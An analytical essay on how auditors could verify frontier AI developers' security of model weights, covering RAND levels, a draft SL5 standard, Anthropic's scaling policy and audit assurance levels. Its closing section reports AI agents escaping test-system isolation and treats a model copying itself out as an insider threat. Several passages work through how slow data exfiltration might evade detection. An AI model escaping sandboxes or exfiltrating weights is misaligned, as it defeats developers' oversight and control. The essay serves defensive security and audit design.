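A claim that model weights are protected from theft means little unless it specifies which attackers they are protected against. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could stop. For each level, it gives a benchmark that lists the minimum measures RAND estimates are needed to reach that level. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below.

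| Level | Attackers the developer can stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the developer's own staff | Software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
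| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND therefore combines a target outcome with a list of benchmarks. It notes that general security frameworks increasingly let organisations define their own requirements, and that organisations then differ widely on how much security is enough. RAND accepts this where a firm mainly protects its own money, but not where a theft could harm the wider public. It also warns that a rigid list can distract a firm from its particular needs, and it does not offer the benchmarks as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

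The benchmarks rest largely on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They agreed more on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which ones contributed most to security. The benchmarks therefore give little help to an auditor who has to decide whether a developer can safely omit one of the measures.

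RAND says a developer at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level addresses, but it uses weaker wording for SL5, the highest level, where someone "could plausibly" claim that the developer stops most of them. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and expected developers to need help from national security agencies.

### A draft standard for the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from AI companies, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to protect against an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and suitable chips. Developers would keep the weights in enclaves on a network with no connection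 to the outside world, and a physical limit on bandwidth would stop a thief from sending the weights out even if other measures failed.

The draft standard is mostly prescriptive, written as additions to an existing American catalogue of security controls. But some of the controls it needs don't exist yet. Developers would have to screen outside data for hidden attacks, although Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They therefore require developers to hold new data in a separate area until automated tools and people have checked it, and to invest in research on better detection. A developer could do all this and pass an audit without being able to detect a sophisticated attack. The draft also leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

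The building rules come from those for American facilities that handle highly classified information. But under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site manager would approve the building, so outsiders would still need someone independent to inspect it.

RAND has since applied the same approach to the know-how behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such know-how and proposes five levels of protection, in a framework RAND calls "descriptive rather than prescriptive". An employee can pass on some insights in a short conversation, which bandwidth limits can't prevent. A clean audit of how a developer protects its weights would therefore give little assurance that a rival couldn't learn to build a similar model.

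### The standard Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic has published its own security standard as part of a policy built on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. The earlier ASL-2 standard called for security that could likely stop most opportunistic attackers and included a few specific measures, such as reviews of suppliers' security. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the stricter ASL-3 standard under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

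The ASL-3 security measures protect the weights against attackers who don't work for a state. According to Anthropic, they include limits on outbound data, control over the software on staff computers, a set procedure for changing systems, and a requirement that two people authorise certain actions. Anthropic selected both these controls and the kinds of attacker they had to stop.

The limits on outbound data rely on the size of the weights, which take much longer to send than an ordinary file. Unusual traffic can also alert the security team, which can then block it. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed, but it did not claim to have reached that point in 2025. An auditor could have confirmed that the limits operated every day of the year, even though Anthropic considered the design unfinished.

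Under the policy, Anthropic expected independent experts to validate its analysis of threats, an audit to test a sample of the controls, and outside specialists to attack its systems regularly. Together, these checks would address whether the controls were sufficient as well as whether they operated as intended. But readers would get assurance from them only if they could see the results, or at least a fair summary.

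The third version of the policy, in 2026, changed what an auditor could hold Anthropic to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that RAND's SL4 became a recommendation for the whole industry and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't implement the required safeguards in time. The new version did not lower any existing safeguards. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the new requirement to protect against insiders. He also thinks Anthropic should try very hard to meet at least the standards it wants to be mandatory for everyone, and doubts the policy will make it do so.

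In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how the company selects these reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain. Somebody other than management therefore has a say in who reviews the company, which was not true of the factories in Gujarat under the old arrangement.

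### The requirement as a list

Suppose a regulator wants every frontier developer to protect its weights from criminal syndicates and from its own staff, as at SL3. The regulator could take five measures from RAND's benchmark and require all of them:

- The developer keeps every copy of the weights on dedicated, centrally managed servers.
- Staff can use the weights only through software that hinders copying.
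- A second person approves any sensitive access.
- The developer has a programme for detecting malicious insiders.
- An elite outside team, with access to the design and code, tries to steal the weights.

The developer submits an inventory of the copies of the weights, the settings of its servers and software, a year's approvals, the insider programme's records and the outside team's report. The auditor checks a sample of the approvals, searches the network for large files missing from the inventory, and asks an engineer to try to copy the weights without using the approved software.

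A reader of a clean report could justifiably believe that the five measures existed and worked on the systems the auditor examined. The report would also make developers easy to compare. It wouldn't show that the measures would stop a syndicate from stealing the weights, because the regulator assumed they would when it wrote the list.

A developer could pass with a copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop if the auditor searched only the data centre. *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' own computers sometimes still hold weights. The fifth measure requires an attempted theft but doesn't require the attempt to fail, so a developer could pass even if the outside team stole the weights and reported it. The regulator could fix this by requiring the developer to close every route the team found and have the team try again.

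### The requirement as a bare outcome

The regulator could instead write a one-sentence requirement: "The developer shall protect the weights from theft by criminal syndicates and by its own staff." The developer would then submit an argument that its controls achieve this, much like the oil operator's case for its refuge.

Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the developer relies on a limit on outbound data to protect them. It can't set the limit too low, because its customers need answers from the model. It chooses five megabytes a second for all traffic from the servers that hold the weights. At that speed, a thief would need more than four and a half days to send out the weights. The developer argues that its staff would notice within a day, when the thief would have less than a quarter of them.

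The auditor first has to check the facts, such as whether the limit covers every connection, and then consider how a thief might avoid detection. One might use only a twentieth of the permitted traffic, or 0.25 megabytes a second, which could look like normal variation. The theft would then take about 93 days, or 23 if the thief accepted some loss of quality and compressed the weights to a quarter of their size. So the argument depends on whether anybody would notice a small rise in traffic that lasted three weeks. The auditor can test this by slowly sending out a dummy file of random numbers without warning the security team.

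RAND's experts disagreed about limits on output too. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that placed little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Two competent auditors could disagree in the same way.

A clean report under the bare outcome would mean that, in the auditor's opinion, the developer could probably stop the stated attackers. This is what the reader wants to know, but the opinion's reliability depends on how well the auditor understands criminal syndicates. If the developer persuades him that criminals give up after a week, he may never send the dummy file slowly enough to test for a more patient theft. The developer can also pass because the auditor, a network expert who knows nothing about bribery, never considers that a thief could pay an engineer to carry out a disk.

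### The requirement as an outcome with a baseline

In a third version, the regulator keeps the sentence about syndicates and staff and adds the five measures as a baseline. The developer may replace three of them if it shows in writing that each replacement would stop the same attacks at least as well. It may not replace the other two, the central storage of all copies and the outside team's attack, and it must close every route the team finds. This resembles the card industry's customised approach, except that the auditor must also judge the overall outcome.

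Suppose the developer doesn't want to require a second person's approval for every sensitive access, because its researchers work at all hours. It instead uses chips that decrypt the weights only inside themselves, so no single employee can read or copy the weights. It submits the usual evidence for the other four measures, a comparison of the chips with second-person approval, and a short argument that the whole arrangement would stop the stated attackers.

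The auditor tests the four measures as he would under the list. For the chips, he asks which thefts a second approver would have prevented, then tries each one. A lone engineer can no longer copy the weights by logging in, but might still be able to install new software on the chips without anyone's approval. If so, the replacement protects the weights less well than the rule would. Finally, the auditor considers attacks that none of the measures address.

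A clean report here contains three findings of different strength. The reader can be fairly sure that the fixed measures worked, somewhat less sure that the chips are as good as a second approver, and least sure that the protections as a whole would stop a syndicate. If the auditor combines these findings into a single "pass", the reader can't tell how far to rely on each one.

The developer could still pass the audit with its weights unprotected if it replaced several measures and the replacements shared a weakness. For example, the chips and the copying software might both rely on the same server for their keys. Each replacement would look good on its own, but a thief who took over that server would defeat both. RAND also warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap in protection against another, so an auditor should reject the argument that excellent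 encryption compensates for poor locks. The auditor might also find all the baseline measures in order and give little thought to the overall outcome.

### How much the auditor takes on trust

None of the three versions specifies how thoroughly the auditor investigates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At higher levels, auditors have access to more information and take less on trust.

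| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months, with queries to several versions of a model and some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Glaring gaps and basic failures of safeguards |
| AAL-2 | Months, with a partial view of the systems' workings, logs, internal records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, selective reporting, gaps between policy and practice |
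| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption | Deliberate deception, even over small hidden training runs |

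Even AAL-4 could miss a completely new method of evasion. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was currently infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit at least $1 million, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 audit might cost little more than 1 per cent of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train.

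The regulator has to choose the assurance level separately from the kind of criterion. If the criterion is the list of five measures, an AAL-1 auditor accepts the developer's inventory and misses the copy on the laptop. An AAL-2 auditor finds it if the laptop, or a log of the download, happens to be in the sample. An AAL-3 auditor will probably find it. But none of them has to consider whether the five measures would stop a syndicate, because that isn't part of the criterion.

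When the standard states only the outcome, an AAL-1 auditor accepts the developer's word that the limit covers every connection, while an AAL-3 auditor measures the traffic. The AAL-3 auditor has much better facts but may share the other's mistaken idea of how patient criminals are. A higher level therefore corrects false or missing facts, while a better criterion changes what the auditor must conclude from them.

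Some combinations make little sense. An AAL-1 auditor who mostly queries a model over the internet learns almost nothing about where the developer keeps the weights, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can protect its public service well and its internal systems badly. An AAL-1 opinion on the outcome alone would therefore mostly repeat the company's own opinion.

### Who decides what to test

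Brundage and colleagues think auditors should define their own measures and criteria for success rather than merely validate an approach the company has already chosen. They also want auditors to be able to widen the scope during the audit. For example, a developer might offer the outside team two weeks to break in over the internet. The auditor could insist on six weeks and an ordinary employee's account, because the requirement covers staff as well as syndicates.

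This freedom would prevent the developer from setting itself an easy test, as online platforms can when they choose their own benchmarks. But it would also make audits harder to compare, and developers could look for an auditor with lenient criteria. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and want predefined criteria for what counts as sufficient evidence, but they concede that nobody has yet produced an accepted set with enough detail. In the meantime, they suggest that auditors record their questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results, and that an oversight body inspect the auditors' work.

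The shortage of auditors is a serious objection to having each auditor design their own tests. In January 2026 there were only a few specialised private evaluators, often focused on particular risks. Many of the people who know the technology best own shares in the AI companies. At SL4, auditors would also need to understand how intelligence agencies operate. If too few people can design a good test, many auditors will design a bad one, and a common set of tests written by the best auditors might serve readers of audit reports better.

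Another objection is confidentiality, because an auditor who chooses his own tests has to understand the system's weak points, and his notes would be valuable to a thief. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that access to technical information improves assurance but increases the security risk, and they suggest giving access in tiers. Internal auditors could see the most sensitive material, although outsiders have less reason to trust them. Brundage and colleagues would have outside auditors work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a protected computing environment that guards both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that customers don't use.

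A government could do the audit itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American auditing regimes, including those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. It found that public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, claims were costly to verify, and failures could badly harm outsiders. Stein and colleagues would still leave AI security audits largely to private firms under public oversight, because such audits are well established in other industries, but would have public bodies take part directly in the deeper tests of models. Leaving security audits to supervised private firms seems reasonable for protection against criminals, but the three factors seem to favour a public auditor for protection against foreign states. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for AI auditing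 as a whole.

The confidentiality objection is weaker for tests than for documents. An outside team can take a dummy file to show that it could have stolen the weights, and the auditor can report that the team succeeded without publishing how. The regulator could therefore specify the kind of attacker to defend against, the developer could choose the controls, and the auditor could choose the attacks used to test them.

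### What outside reviewers have examined

Few published reviews have come close to this. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues noted that developers obtain security certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO, but found little evidence that outside assurance covered compliance with the developers' frontier safety frameworks. A SOC 2 report may leave out the weights if the developer has promised customers only that it will protect their data.

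Brundage and colleagues found that most reviews up to the end of 2025 tested what models could do and, increasingly, how they tended to behave. Evaluators usually had no more access than ordinary users. The most extensive access that Brundage and colleagues knew of in the pilots with METR and Apollo Research was queries to the model, its written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, a few internal documents, one staff interview and the company's private assurances on specific points.

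METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its own models has been counted among the first AAL-1 audits. METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. In another review, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also considered how capable later models might become, partly using information OpenAI shared privately. Outsiders also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, but OpenAI published that model's weights, so nobody needed to steal them. These reviews provided useful evidence about the models, but hardly any about whether a criminal could copy the weights of a closed model.

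In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The review was closer to an audit of controls than to a model evaluation, because querying a finished model would not have revealed these vulnerabilities. The reviewers hadn't verified the fixes, so the review was better evidence that the earlier controls were weak than that the new ones worked well.

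### When isolation failed

In 2026 the isolation of several developers' test systems failed, and AI agents reached computers or networks that they should not have been able to access. An agent that gets out of a test system hasn't necessarily stolen any weights, which may be on other machines. But developers use similar barriers to keep weights in, so an auditor should ask why the test systems' barriers failed.

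A barrier that somebody configured wrongly doesn't operate as designed, as when an OpenAI model exploited a configuration error in September. An auditor could have found such an error by checking the settings, provided that the sample included that system while the error was present. If an agent finds a way through a barrier that is working as intended, the design was insufficient, and an auditor could have checked every setting on every system and still reported no exceptions.

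Auditors could ask each developer for a list of all such failures in the past year. They should sort the list by cause themselves, since a developer may find it less embarrassing to blame a wrong setting than a bad design. If eight out of ten failures were wrong settings, automatic checks would probably help more than a stricter standard. If most were new routes through working barriers, the developer needs people to attack its designs, and a clean record of settings shouldn't reassure anyone.

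The failures also complicate the list of attackers. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, by which it mainly means employees. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a separate kind of insider. Their draft has no measures specific to this threat, though they expect many of the defences against states to help and will probably address it more directly in later versions. An agent may have wide access to the developer's systems and can work overnight without arousing suspicion. A regulator who requires protection from "the developer's own staff" should specify whether that includes the developer's AI agents. Otherwise the auditor may test only the defences against human staff.
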